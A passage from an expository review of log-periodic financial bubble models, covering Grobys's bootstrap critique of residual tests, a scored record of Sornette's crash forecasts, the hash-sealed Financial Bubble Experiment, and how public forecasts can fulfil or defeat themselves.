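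Grobys examined the augmented Dickey-Fuller test, which Lin and colleagues and many later researchers apply to the residuals, the gaps between the actual log-prices and the fitted curve. They use it to check whether the residuals keep returning towards zero or wander without limit. The test regresses each change in the residual on the residual's previous value. A strongly negative statistic indicates a strong pull towards zero, and researchers compare it with published critical values. In the version Grobys used, they can reject wandering at the 1% level if the statistic is below −2.57.

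The table is meant for raw data, not residuals. The fitting procedure chooses a curve that stays close to the prices, so the residuals will hover around zero to some extent even if the curve reflects no real pattern.

To find out how much this matters, Grobys used a bootstrap, a method that builds artificial data by resampling real data:

1. Calculate the monthly or daily returns of the real index.
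2. Draw returns from this list at random, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new list is as long as the original.
3. Compound the drawn returns into an artificial price series. It has roughly the same average growth and the same mix of large and small movements as the real index, but the random order destroys any log-periodic pattern.
4. Fit the log-periodic curve to the artificial prices, with the same limits and starting values as for the real ones, and run the test on the residuals.
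5. Repeat this 1,000 times. The share of artificial series that pass at the published cut-off is the true false-positive rate, and the most extreme 1% of the statistics give a corrected cut-off.

At the 1% level, about ten of the 1,000 artificial series should pass. For the monthly S&P 500 data, 848 did.

| | S&P 500, monthly, 1871–2022 | S&P 500, daily, 1980–1986 | Gold futures, daily, 2015–2024 |
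|---|---|---|---|
| Test statistic for the real prices | −3.23 | −2.62 | −4.62 |
| Artificial series that pass at −2.57 | 84.8% | 82.8% | 81.0% |
| Corrected 1% cut-off | −5.24 | −5.19 | −5.05 |
| Corrected p-value for the real prices | 0.596 | 0.813 | 0.058 |

All three real series pass at the published cut-off but fail at the corrected one. The corrected p-value is the share of artificial series with a statistic at least as negative as the real one. In the daily data from before the 1987 crash, about 81% of the artificial series appeared to follow the curve more closely than the real index did. Gold is significant at the 10% level but not at 5%.

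The 0.2% from Lin and colleagues is the share of fits whose parameters met the limits. Grobys forced every fit to stay within similar limits, and his 84.8% is the share of those fits that passed the residual test. His limits were also looser in places. In more than half of his artificial monthly series, the fitted ω was below 6, which Lin and colleagues' rule would have excluded. His result means that passing the residual test at the published cut-off adds almost nothing to the evidence for a bubble, but not that the whole method would find a bubble in 85% of random series.

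One remaining disagreement is that most residuals failed the residual tests in the simulations by Lin and colleagues, while most passed in Grobys's. Different cut-offs may explain some of this. The published 1% cut-off for a Dickey-Fuller test that includes a constant is about −3.43. A little under half of Grobys's artificial series would pass at that cut-off, which is still far more than 1%.

### What the bootstrap leaves out

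Drawing returns in random order removes any log-periodic pattern, but it also removes volatility clustering, the long calm and turbulent spells seen in real markets. These spells might make false patterns more or less common. Grobys criticises Lin and colleagues for using a GARCH model that may understate how long the spells last. This criticism is weak because the two parameters that control persistence in their model add up to 0.996, where 1 would mean that a shock to volatility never fades, and his own main simulation has no persistence.

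He repeated the monthly test by drawing runs of consecutive returns, about 13 months long on average, which keeps much of the clustering, and got broadly the same results. The check does not cover daily data, where clustering is stronger and where most researchers fit the curve.

Failing the corrected test is also weak evidence that no bubble existed. Grobys acknowledges that a single test on a whole sample may miss a short bubble near the sample's end, and the market in 1986 may have been such a case. To measure how strong the evidence from a failed test is, researchers could add a log-periodic pattern to artificial prices and count how often the corrected test finds it.

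Finally, the result concerns one test on one window at a time. The confidence indicator that Sornette's group uses depends on filters applied to many windows, and some versions do not use this residual test. A fair bootstrap of the indicator would have to repeat the whole procedure, with every window and filter, on each artificial series. For studies that relied on the published table, Grobys's proposal to recalculate the cut-offs is sound and would probably remove many of the bubbles they reported.

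### Explosive-root tests

The main econometric alternative drops the oscillations and the critical time. The economists Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu developed tests for an explosive root, which means that the higher the price is, the faster it tends to rise. The simplest version regresses each change in the log-price on its previous level:

change in log-price = α + ρ × previous log-price + recent changes + noise

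If ρ (rho) is zero, the price is a random walk, and if ρ is positive, each rise tends to make the next one larger. The test uses the same type of regression as the residual test, but runs it on prices instead of residuals and looks for a positive coefficient instead of a negative one. Because a bubble may fill only part of the sample, one version (SADF) repeats the test on windows that start on the same date and grow longer, and another (GSADF) also varies the starting date. Both use the highest statistic from all their windows, so they need stricter cut-offs than a single test does.

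Grobys ran the simplest version on the same S&P 500 data. At a nominal 1% level, it detected explosive growth in 13% of the artificial monthly series and 8.7% of the daily ones. Both rates are well above 1% but far below the residual test's. With corrected cut-offs, the real monthly series showed mild explosive growth (p = 0.037), but the daily series from before the 1987 crash did not. Grobys gives the daily series' p-value as 0.593 in one place and 0.392 in another, and only the second is consistent with his simulated values.

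These tests need fewer assumptions than the log-periodic model, but they can only indicate that a price has been growing explosively, not when the growth will end. Like the log-periodic model, they cannot show whether the cause is speculation or a real acceleration in companies' profits.

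## The scored record of log-periodic forecasts

A forecast published in advance tests the log-periodic model better than any fit to past prices, because the forecaster cannot adjust the window, the filters or the formula after seeing the outcome. Sornette and other modellers have made many such forecasts since the 1990s and regard most of them as successes.

The table compares their verdicts with a stricter one. A forecast that a bubble would end counts as a hit if the price peaked inside the stated window and then fell by at least 10%. From November 2009 onwards, the table uses the windows that the forecasters gave a 90% chance of containing the end of the bubble. For Shanghai in 2009, it uses a 60% window. Some of the older forecasts were vaguer, so scoring them takes more judgement.

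| Made | Claim | Window | Outcome | Forecasters' verdict | Strict verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1995 | Crash in Japanese government bonds | Autumn 1995 | No crash | Left out of papers reporting the 1997 success | Miss |
| September 1997 | Crash in US shares | Autumn 1997 | 11% fall in October, record high in December | Success | Hit, but later falls in the pattern never came |
| January 1999 | Nikkei index rises to about 20,500 | One year | Rose 37% to 18,934 | Success | Right direction, 8% short; not a crash forecast |
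| August 2002 | S&P 500 falls below 700 | By mid-2004 | Above 1,100 | Failure | Miss |
| June 2005 | US house-price boom ends | Around mid-2006 | Prices peaked in mid-2006 | Success | Hit |
| July 2009 | Bubble in Shanghai shares ends | 17–27 July 2009 | Peaked on 4 August, then fell 23% | Success | Eight days late |
| November 2009 | Bubble in Brazilian shares ends | 19 October–17 December 2009 | 11% fall that began about two weeks after the window | Success | Miss |
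| November 2009 | Bubble in euro-area company bonds ends | 11 October 2009–9 February 2010 | Growth slowed in August and September 2009 | Bubble ended before the forecast | Miss |
| November 2009 | Bubble in gold ends | 13 October 2009–7 September 2010 | 13% fall, then a new high | Success | Hit, in a very wide window |
| December 2009 | Bubble in cotton ends | 5 December 2009–9 April 2010 | 12% fall, then a further rise | Partial success or failure | Hit on the fall, miss on the end of the bubble |
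| November 2010 | Bubbles in 25 assets end | Mostly November and December 2010 | Most fell together in mid-November | Top mark for at least 15 | Close to a single test |
| Before June 2015 | Chinese shares are in a bubble | No sealed window | Fell by about a third from 12 June | Success | Hit on the bubble, date not testable |

### Bonds in 1995 and shares in 1997

In May 1995 Sornette fitted the log-periodic curve to Japanese government bond prices and predicted a crash that autumn. He told the physicist Jean-Pierre Aguilar, who bought put options (which gain value when a price falls) for the fund manager CFM. The crash did not come, and CFM avoided a loss only through careful trading. Aguilar and his co-authors disclosed the episode in a critical paper, *Are financial crashes predictable?* (Laloux, Potters and colleagues, 1999). One of them, Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, had written an early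 paper on the log-periodic pattern with Sornette.

Laloux and colleagues published the failure of the bond options bet because physicists were by then celebrating a success. On 18 September 1997, the Belgian magazine *Tendances* published a crash prediction by a group that included Marcel Ausloos and Nicolas Vandewalle. The S&P 500 fell 7% on 27 October. In footnotes to two physics papers, Sornette and his co-authors then cited as proof a bet on the pattern that had paid five to one. Laloux and colleagues pointed out that these odds meant option prices already implied about a 20% chance of such a fall. If the bond options had offered similar odds, someone betting at random on both occasions would have had a 36% chance of winning at least once.

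The pattern also required more than one fall, since the gaps between lows should keep shrinking by a constant factor until the critical time. Laloux and colleagues picked out five major lows in the S&P 500 between 1994 and October 1997. The first three gaps were 403, 182 and 97 trading days, so the second was 0.45 times the first and the third was 0.53 times the second. At that rate, the fifth low was due about 48 trading days after the fourth. It came after 44, in October 1997.

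But a sixth low should then have followed about 20 trading days later, at the end of November, and perhaps a seventh nine days after that, and neither occurred. Adding up all the remaining gaps puts the critical time between mid-December 1997 and early January 1998. By then the S&P 500 had already set a new record, and it went on rising until July. The choice of lows was also partly subjective. Hong Kong's index had lows at the same five dates, but it had at least two other obvious ones between the first and the second, and if those are counted, the gaps no longer shrink by a constant factor.

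Two other physicists, Gluzman and Yukalov, had used related ideas to predict the October fall. They then predicted that the S&P 500 would drop 13% in March 1998, but it rose 5%. Laloux and colleagues tested the pair's method on monthly data from 1990 to early 1998 and found typical errors of 6% to 12%, depending on the version. Assuming that next month's price would equal this month's gave an error of 2.8%.

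### Tokyo, Shanghai and American houses

The forecast that helped the model's reputation most was of a rise in the Japanese stock market. In January 1999, when the Nikkei was near a 14-year low, Johansen and Sornette predicted that it would recover to about 20,500 within a year. They treated the market's long decline since 1990 as an "antibubble", in which investors still imitate one another but the price oscillations slow down instead of speeding up. The Nikkei ended 1999 at 18,934 and passed 20,500 the following spring.

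This was a good forecast, since few observers expected such a strong recovery. Johansen and Sornette calculated that its success should raise a neutral reader's confidence in the model from 50% to 95%. That requires evidence 19 times as likely if the model is right as if it is wrong, which is a lot to draw from one outcome. A reader who accepts the method also has to lower the figure after a comparable failure, and a forecast for the S&P 500 soon failed.

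Later forecasts went better. In June 2005 Zhou and Sornette wrote that the boom in American house prices would probably turn in about mid-2006, and it did. On 10 July 2009 *The Chinese Equity Bubble: Ready to Burst*, by Bastiaensen, Cauwels, Sornette and colleagues, gave 17 to 27 July as the most likely dates for a crash in Shanghai. The Shanghai index peaked on 4 August, eight days after that window, and lost 23% by the end of the month. The forecast was still useful, because the index ended August well below its level on 10 July.

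In 2015 Sornette's group reported a bubble in Chinese shares on its public website before the Shanghai index peaked on 12 June and then lost about a third of its value in less than four weeks. The diagnosis was right, but the shares had more than doubled in a year and many other people were also calling it a bubble. Booms that steep often end in a crash, so a correct diagnosis is less informative than a correct date would be.

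### The S&P 500 forecast of August 2002

The S&P 500 forecast is the most useful for judging the model, because it set out a path for nearly two years and the forecasters updated it publicly every month. In *The US 2000-2002 Market Descent*, Sornette and Zhou noticed that American share prices since 1996 resembled Japanese ones 11 years earlier. They concluded that the S&P 500 had been in an antibubble since about 9 August 2000, and used data up to 24 August 2002 to extend the curve.

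In an antibubble the gaps between lows should grow by a constant factor. The lows that Sornette and Zhou identified, from October 2000 to 23 July 2002, were 69, 105, 170 and 305 days apart, so each gap was 1.5 to 1.8 times the one before. At the latest ratio, the next gap would be 547 days and the next low would fall on 21 January 2004. The forecast from the full curve was similar. The market would rise until the end of 2002 or early 2003, fall strongly to a low in the first half of 2004 and then recover. Sornette repeated the forecast in his review of the model.

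The forecast went wrong within weeks. On 9 October 2002, 78 days after its July low, the S&P 500 closed lower still, at 777. That was the bottom of the bear market, and the index did not close lower until November 2008. In March 2003 Sornette and Zhou, in *The US 2000-2003 Market Descent*, nevertheless claimed to have correctly predicted the recovery up to the end of 2002. The index did recover from its October low, but they had not predicted that low, and the index ended the year more than 6% below its level when they made the forecast. They admitted missing the drop in early 2003 and thought uncertainty over the coming war in Iraq was probably the cause. "We stand by our prediction", they wrote, and asked readers to judge it over the whole period to the summer of 2004.

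The forecast failed badly over that period. In *When Stock Market Models Crash*, Steve LeCompte, an investment writer who logged the monthly updates, gives the forecast levels as read from the published charts. The original curve peaked at about 1,000 in the first half of 2003, fell below 700 by mid-2004 and recovered to about 800 by mid-2005. The S&P 500 did reach 1,000 in June 2003, but it was above 1,100 in mid-2004, about 60% higher than forecast, and at about 1,200 a year later.

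| Update | Forecast low in 2004 | Forecast for mid-2005 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | Below 700 | About 800 |
| October–December 2002 | Well below 700 | Below 800 |
| January 2003 | Below 700, but later in the year | Below 800 |
| February–May 2003 | Just below 600 | About 620 |
| June–November 2003 | Above 600 | About 650 |
| Actual | Above 1,100 in mid-2004 | About 1,200 |

New data mostly made the forecast worse. The curve was at its lowest in the spring of 2003, just as the market began a recovery that lasted more than four years.

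Around the end of 2003 the forecasters announced that the antibubble might be over. Zhou and Sornette had devised a test for this in *Testing the Stability of the 2000 US Stock Market "Antibubble"*. They simulated many continuations of the S&P 500 from August 2003, some following the log-periodic curve and others a random walk, and compared both groups with the actual prices six months later. The actual prices resembled the random walks. Zhou and Sornette estimated that the test needs three to six months of new data to detect such a change, by which time anyone betting on the forecast would have lost a lot of money.

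They did not entirely abandon the antibubble. They blamed the Federal Reserve's interest-rate policy and the weak dollar, and found that the antibubble persisted when they priced the S&P 500 in pounds or euros. But they had tried seven alternatives to the dollar. Only the pound and the euro gave much better fits, and the yen and silver gave worse ones. Changing the currency also does not make the original forecast correct. In euros, the index in mid-2004 was only a few per cent below its August 2002 level, whereas the forecast had put it more than a quarter below.

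The forecasters stopped updating their forecasts in December 2004. In *Fundamental Factors versus Herding in the 2000-2005 US Stock Market and Prediction*, Zhou and Sornette write that their projections for the American market "have not been verified". They attributed this to their model, which included only imitation among investors and left out the economy, the Federal Reserve, foreign investors and the dollar.

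If leaving out the economy had caused the failure, adding economic factors to the model should have helped, but Zhou and Sornette's own results did not support this explanation. They added interest rates, expected volatility and exchange rates. When they kept the original assumption that rational investors are exactly compensated for the risk of a crash, the version with interest rates and volatility fitted very badly. They then dropped the assumption, which improved the fit, and compared several combinations of factors. The best model was a more elaborate log-periodic curve with no economic factors.

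They used that curve for a new forecast in May 2005, which also failed. According to LeCompte, the forecast was for the S&P 500 to fall to about 1,080 by the end of 2005 and 980 by the end of 2006. The index ended those years at 1,248 and 1,418. Later in 2005, Sornette put the chance of moderate growth up to 2007 at only 15%.

The forecasters' statistical evidence looked strong at first. In August 2002 a standard test gave more than 99.8% confidence that adding a second, faster oscillation improved the curve. Zhou and Sornette later found this kind of test fragile when they used it to check whether the S&P 500 needed the more elaborate formula. On daily data, the test gave a probability of 8 in a trillion that such a strong result would occur by chance. On weekly data the probability was 1.3%, and when they simulated the noise by shuffling month-long blocks of the actual errors, it was 11%.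 The test assumes that errors on different days are independent, which is not true of share prices.

A vaguer forecast did better. Sornette and Zhou recalled an earlier prediction that the world's stock markets would consolidate for 5 to 10 years from about 1999. This was broadly right, as the S&P 500 was lower at the end of 2009 than at the end of 1999. But the prediction gave no path or date that an investor could have used, and it was based on very long-run growth in population, output and share prices rather than a curve fitted to the recent decline.

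### How to seal a forecast

Publishing forecasts one by one leaves two problems. A forecaster can quietly forget the failures, and people who read a forecast may act on it. Sornette's group at ETH Zurich tried to solve both in November 2009 with the Financial Bubble Experiment, which used sealed forecasts. Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2010), in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, explain that they also wanted to avoid legal liability and speculation on their results. The method has four steps:

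1. The team writes a document that names the asset and the dates between which its bubble should end, and keeps it secret.
2. It runs the file through a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short string of letters and numbers. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second document that produces the same string.
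3. It posts this digital fingerprint in a public archive run by someone else, which records the date.
4. On a date fixed beforehand, it releases the document. Anyone can run the file through the same formula and check that the fingerprint matches.

The team at first used an older formula called MD5. Its security was in doubt, so four days later they added fingerprints from the stronger SHA-2 family.

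A fingerprint proves that a document existed on a certain date and has not changed since, but a forecaster could still seal a hundred different forecasts and release only the best. Sornette and colleagues guarded against this by listing all their fingerprints in one public document and promising to reveal every forecast, successful or not.

A fingerprint also doesn't define success. The team set out to test whether bubbles can be diagnosed before they end, and whether forecasts of the end are more reliable than chance. But they put off quantifying "chance" and conceded that it would have been better to define success in advance. They chose their measures while the experiment was running, which gave them some of the freedom that sealing the forecasts was supposed to remove.

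### The first four sealed forecasts

The team scanned thousands of price series every week and picked the strongest log-periodic patterns. For each asset they fitted the curve to many windows of past prices, added artificial series with similar noise, and collected the resulting critical times. They gave the bubble a 60% chance of ending between the 20th and 80th percentiles of those times (the narrow window) and a 90% chance of ending between the 5th and 95th (the wide window).

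| Asset | Windows of past prices that passed the filters | Narrow window (60%) | Largest later fall, up to 27 April 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian shares (Ibovespa) | 69 of 212 | 27 October–29 November 2009 | 11% in 30 days |
| Euro-area company bonds (Merrill Lynch) | 11 of 619 | 27 October 2009–16 January 2010 | 0.7% in 13 days |
| Gold | 118 of 417 | 5 November 2009–25 February 2010 | 13% in 68 days |
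| Cotton | not stated | 31 December 2009–16 March 2010 | 12% in 32 days |

Sornette and colleagues counted Brazil and gold as clear successes. They looked for a "change of regime", which can be a crash or a levelling off, and measured it by the largest fall, the share of days on which the price rose, and a smoothed growth rate.

In Brazil, the 11% fall began about two weeks after even the wide window had closed, so the claim of success depends on the other two measures, and both are weak. The share of rising days over the previous 90 days peaked at 65% in the middle of the wide window and then dropped back to about 50%. A share that high almost always drops back, whether or not a bubble has ended. The smoothed growth rate fell nearly to zero inside the window, but the team calculated it from 120 or 180 days centred on each date. The 180-day version for late November therefore includes prices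 up to late February, and the January fall lowers the November figure. The price kept rising after the forecast, and the later fall returned it roughly to its level when the team sealed the document.

The team acknowledged that its bond forecast was wrong. The index's growth had slowed from 20% a year to 9.1% one or two months before the forecast. There were already warning signs, since fewer than 2% of the windows had passed the filters, compared with about 30% for Brazil and gold. The team later developed a bubble index and wrote that it would have kept them from choosing these bonds. This seems likely, but such improvements are easy to find once the result is known.

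Gold is the most plausible hit, because its 13% fall began well inside the narrow window. But its wide window was 329 days long. The written procedure kept only critical times within six months of the last data, which would have closed the wide window at the end of April 2010. The published window runs to 7 September, so the team cannot have applied that limit to gold. They also declared success more than four months before the window closed. In May gold rose above its December peak, and the team's next sealed document listed gold, priced in Swiss francs, as being in a bubble.

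The cotton result was ambiguous, and the team called it a partial success or failure. A 12% fall began inside the window, but cotton had fallen by similar amounts in the previous year, and the price soon recovered. The bubble index showed a bubble still in progress, and the team suggested that they had found a "baby" bubble growing into a larger one.

The university's press article, also titled *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (ETH Zurich, 2010), was less careful. It says that all four assets showed a clear change of regime, although the team's report found none for cotton. It also contains several errors that the report corrects. The team sealed the first three forecasts on 2 November, not 23 November. The wide windows had a stated probability of 90%, not 95%, and Brazil's narrow window ended in November 2009, not November 2010.

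### How often chance would do as well

Falls of 11% to 13% are common in volatile assets. If a price follows a random walk without a trend, the chance that it gets through a period without ever falling by a fraction D from an earlier peak is approximately

(4 ÷ π) × e^(−π²σ²T ÷ 8d²)

where σ is the yearly volatility, T is the length of the period in years and d is −ln(1 − D). The approximation works well when the fall is not too large compared with the volatility. For six months it gives:

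| Yearly volatility | Chance of a fall of at least 11% | Chance of a fall of at least 13% |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 54% | 38% |
| 20% | 79% | 64% |
| 25% | 93% | 83% |

Gold's volatility was somewhat below 20% at the time, and Brazilian shares are usually more volatile than gold. An upward trend would lower these figures a little, but a fall as large as the ones the team reported was still more likely than not in an ordinary six months.

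Predicting when the fall will begin is harder, but some of the windows covered most of the period the team checked. Gold's wide window covered all of it, so a fall beginning at any time in that period would have counted as a hit. A date picked at random from the period would land in the narrow window 17% of the time for Brazil, 62% for gold and 60% for cotton. The team had two hits in these three forecasts. Chance alone would produce 1.4 on average, and two or more about 45% of the time.

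The first round gives no evidence that the windows were better than random ones, but this comparison does not show that the method has no skill. With only three falls to check, even a fairly good forecaster would have trouble beating chance convincingly, and the team said major crashes are too rare for an experiment like theirs. A comparison with other fast-rising assets would be a stricter test.

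### The second and third rounds

The second volume of *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2010) named seven assets and gave windows for four of them: palladium, platinum, the Nasdaq index and American property shares. The data ended on 12 May 2010, but the public archive did not receive the fingerprint until 31 May. By then all four wide windows had opened, and markets around the world had dropped sharply. The fingerprint shows only that the document existed on 31 May, so it cannot prove that the team made the forecasts before the fall.

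The Nasdaq forecast also fails the strict rule, because the index peaked on 23 April and the forecast's wide window ran from 28 May to 19 August. The index fell about another 14% between the last day of data and early July, but by 1 November, when the team released the names, it was higher than on 12 May. The model dates the end of the rise, so the July low doesn't count as a hit, although someone who treats that low as the end of the bubble could call the forecast a success.

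The third round was much larger. In the third volume of *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) identified 27 bubbles in November 2010 and gave date windows for 25 of them. They scored their own forecasts from −1 to 1 on a scale they called "somewhat subjective". Their diagnosis of a bubble got the top mark for 24 of the 27 assets. At least 15 of the 25 date windows also got the top mark, and at least three got the lowest (Taiwan's share index, Starbucks and the equipment company United Rentals).

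This record is less impressive than it would be if the forecasts were independent. Woodard and colleagues marked at least 20 of the 25 assets as having had a major correction within three days of 10 November, the last day of their data. Shares, metals and crops fell together that week. Because 23 of the 25 wide windows were already open on 10 November, a single worldwide fall could make most of the forecasts correct. Some of the falls had probably begun by the time the archive received the fingerprint on 12 November.

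Many of the falls were also short. The Nasdaq-100, whose window got the top mark, was about a tenth higher when the team published its scores in May 2011 than on the day of the forecast. Cotton had the most precise forecast, with a window of two days, 12 and 13 November. Its price dropped steeply at that time, but then recovered and passed two dollars a pound in March 2011, far above its November peak. The bubble had therefore not ended in November, if "bubble" means a rise that cannot last.

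A fair score for the third round would need a control group. The team was scanning thousands of price series and could have marked the others in the same way, over the same windows. If 60% of fast-rising assets without a log-periodic pattern had also earned the top mark in November 2010, the pattern would have added nothing. If only 20% had, the 25 forecasts would be the best evidence so far that the model can help date the end of a bubble.

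## How a published warning can change the crash it predicts

Within three weeks of the Nasdaq's fall on 14 April 2000, Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *The Nasdaq crash of April 2000*, had fitted the log-periodic curve to the bubble that preceded it. They ended with a problem that no improvement in the curve would solve. Suppose someone had a reliable method and announced that a crash was a few weeks away. Johansen and Sornette described three possible results:

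- Nobody believes the warning, and the market crashes.
- Everybody believes it, and their panic causes a crash.
- Enough investors think it may be right that they sell some of their shares, the bubble deflates, and no crash comes.

In his later review, Sornette added that if a crash followed an ignored warning, critics would call the forecaster lucky. If it followed a warning that people believed, critics would blame the panic. If the bubble deflated, they would call the theory unreliable. Even a forecaster with a very good method might therefore never get credit for it.

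The claim that a warning prevented the crash could excuse a bad method, since it can be made about any failed warning. Johansen and Sornette twice found a log-periodic pattern that pointed to a crash, in October 1997 and October 1999, and both times the market dipped and quickly recovered. They explained these false alarms by saying that their model allows a bubble to end without a crash, not by claiming that their warnings had prevented one. Sornette had elsewhere counted the 1997 forecast as a success.

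The three cases leave out a mixed one, in which only some investors believe a warning. Their selling could set off the crash early, and the forecaster would then be right about the crash but wrong about the date because of the warning itself.

### Bank runs, share prices and broken regularities

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" and used a bank run to illustrate it in 1948. Patomäki's *Reflexivity of Anticipations in Economics and Political Economy* explains Merton's point that a false belief can lead people to behave in ways that make it true. A sound bank might have $100 million of deposits, $10 million in cash and $95 million in loans. If a rumour that it is insolvent leads depositors to withdraw $40 million, the bank has to raise $30 million by selling loans in a hurry. If it gets 80 cents on the dollar, it loses $7.5 million. That is more than the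 $5 million by which its assets exceeded its deposits, so the bank is now insolvent.

Whether a warning fulfils or defeats itself depends partly on what people gain from copying one another. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Bank depositors are trackers, because each wants to withdraw if the others will. Drivers choosing between two roads are hermits, so a forecast of heavy traffic on one can keep that road clear. A stock market contains both types. Some shareholders sell because they expect others to sell, while bargain hunters buy when the price drops.

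The investor George Soros describes a longer loop, which he calls reflexivity. In an essay for the *Journal of Economic Methodology*, he argues that people think both to understand the world and to change it to their advantage, and that these two functions can interfere with each other. Unlike a remark about the rain, saying "I love you" can change how both people feel. In financial markets, investors try to judge what a company will earn, and the price they set can alter those earnings.

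One way a warning can change the crash it predicts is by reducing what companies raise from selling new shares. Suppose a company earns $100 a year and has 100 shares, so it earns $1 per share. It sells 20 new shares and invests the money at a 10% annual return. If the share price is $50, the company raises $1,000, its profit doubles to $200, and earnings per share rise to $1.67. If the price is $5, it raises only $100, its profit rises to $110, and earnings per share fall to $0.92. A warning that lowered the share price would also lower the earnings per share that were supposed to justify that price.

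Soros says that such feedback can bring beliefs and reality closer together or drive them further apart, and that the second kind must eventually reverse. He claims that this explains and predicts financial markets better than the theory that they are efficient. But the idea does not specify when a boom will reverse, so it is hard to test as a forecasting method. Soros argues that social science cannot be expected to predict as well as physics.

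In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas raised a different problem, now known as the Lucas critique. Economists estimate their models from data collected under one policy, and people may behave differently under another. For example, if a government keeps inflation high, firms come to expect it and change their hiring and pricing. The higher inflation then stops producing the lower unemployment that many economists in the 1960s expected from it.

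An early warning model can become less reliable once people act on it, because researchers fit it to years when nobody did. Suppose banks learn that supervisors will release capital and support lending in a crisis, and respond by making riskier loans. A credit-to-GDP gap of 10 points would then mean a higher risk of a crisis than it did in the historical data. Patomäki objects that Lucas showed only that such relationships can change. How much they change in a particular case is an empirical question.

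Goodhart's law, from Charles Goodhart's 1975 paper on British monetary policy, is that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when officials use it for control. Before 1971, the amount of money in Britain had moved fairly consistently with incomes and interest rates, and the authorities hoped to use this relationship to steer the economy. After a reform in September 1971 removed direct controls on bank lending, banks cut their margins to win customers and lent much more, and the relationship broke down. Patomäki doubts that this is a good example of the law, because the banks might have done the same even if officials had not been trying to control the money supply.

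The mechanism is still plausible. If a supervisor flags every bank whose loans grow by more than 15% a year, a bank can move new loans into a separate fund that it has promised to support. Measured loan growth then falls while the bank's risk stays the same. In Lucas's argument, by contrast, the supervisor could measure everything correctly and still misjudge the risk.

### When a public forecast can still be right

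Oskar Morgenstern, later one of the founders of game theory, argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecast can still be correct if the forecaster knows how people will react to it and allows for that reaction.

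Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give a simple version of the proof. Call the announced probability of a crash a and the probability that results from the announcement R(a). The announcement is correct if

a = R(a)

A square graph can show the reaction curve, with the announced probability along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side. A forecast is correct wherever the curve meets the diagonal on which the two probabilities are equal. The curve starts on the left edge, at or above this diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. If the reaction is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, the curve must meet the diagonal somewhere, so at least one public forecast must be correct.

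For example, suppose that a crash has a probability of 0.6 if nobody announces anything, and that investors become more careful as the announced probability rises:

R(a) = 0.6 − 0.5a

Suppose the risk of a crash is 0.6 without a warning. A forecaster who announces 0.6 reduces the risk to 0.3 and will seem to have exaggerated. Announcing 0.4 reduces the risk to 0.4, so this forecast is correct.

If the same situation kept recurring, the forecaster could find this figure by trial and error. Announcing 0.6 produces a risk of 0.3, announcing 0.3 produces 0.45, and announcing 0.45 produces 0.375. The error halves each time because the risk changes by half as much as the announcement. This method can fail if the reaction is stronger. If the risk is 1 − 1.5a, with a minimum of zero, 0.4 is still correct, but starting at 0.5 gives 0.25, then 0.625, 0.06 and 0.91, and the results end up alternating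 between 0 and 1.

The theorem proves that a correct forecast exists, but it is little help in finding it. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster has to know a lot, including how far people will believe the forecast. If investors in the first example react only half as strongly, the risk is 0.6 − 0.25a, and the correct announcement is 0.48. If the forecaster still announced 0.4, the risk would be 0.5. Crashes are too rare for a forecaster to learn from experience how investors react, and people's trust may change after each forecast.

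The example also contradicts the sociologist Richard Henshel's claim, which Patomäki repeats, that a self-defeating reaction always makes a forecast less accurate. Without the reaction, an announcement of 0.4 would be too low, but the reaction makes it correct. Henshel also draws a useful distinction between predicting that prices will fall and predicting by how much. A self-fulfilling reaction makes the first kind of forecast more accurate, but it can make the second kind less accurate. If the forecast is for a 20% fall, for example, the reaction may push prices down by 40%.

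### Alarms that look wrong and forecasts that make themselves true

The theorem influenced later economics, including John Muth's 1961 work on rational expectations, the idea that people use available information without systematic error. But *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) notes an objection from Henshel and others that real reactions are rarely continuous. For example, supervisors either raise a capital requirement or leave it alone, and a lender either renews a loan or refuses.

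Suppose a supervisor must either sound an alarm or stay silent, and sounding it cuts the risk of a crash from 0.6 to 0.1. Either choice will probably look wrong. Nine times in ten no crash follows the alarm, so it looks false, and six times in ten a crash follows silence, so the supervisor seems to have missed it. Sounding the alarm is still the better choice unless it does great harm itself, because it prevents five crashes in every ten such situations.

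Announcing a probability instead does not help if people react only when it reaches a certain level. Suppose the crash risk is 0.6 when the announced probability is below 0.3, and 0.1 otherwise. No single announcement then matches the risk that follows it. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can solve this problem by choosing between announcements at random. Here, the forecaster could announce 0.29 about 39% of the time and 0.30 the rest of the time, and crashes would follow about 30% of the announcements overall.

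This accuracy is rather hollow. Crashes would follow 60% of the announcements of 0.29 and only 10% of the announcements of 0.30, so the forecasts are right only if readers treat the two announcements as the same. Perdomo shows that forecasts can pass a very wide range of such tests and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. His method also learns from repeated trials, and halving the error he guarantees takes four times as many trials, which is impractical for crashes.

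Other reactions move the risk towards the forecast. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models the resulting risk as a weighted average of the announced probability and the original one. If the weights are equal and the original risk is 0.2, an announcement of 0.6 raises the risk to 0.4. The forecast was 0.4 too high when it was announced, but it will appear to have been only 0.2 too high.

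If people react strongly enough to a forecast, more than one forecast can be correct. Suppose a bank's risk of failure is 0.1 if the announced probability is below 0.3, and 0.9 if it is above. Announcing 0.1 keeps depositors calm, while announcing 0.9 causes a run. Both forecasts are correct, and both have an expected Brier score of 0.09. The scores therefore don't show that announcing 0.9 causes an average of eight more failures in every ten cases than announcing 0.1.

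Palacio-Vera reaches a similar conclusion about groups made up only of trackers. A secret forecast of their behaviour is generally unreliable, because the outcome depends on expectations that can change without notice. But if the forecast is public and everyone believes it, it will come true, because it sets those expectations.

### Accurate forecasts and useful forecasts

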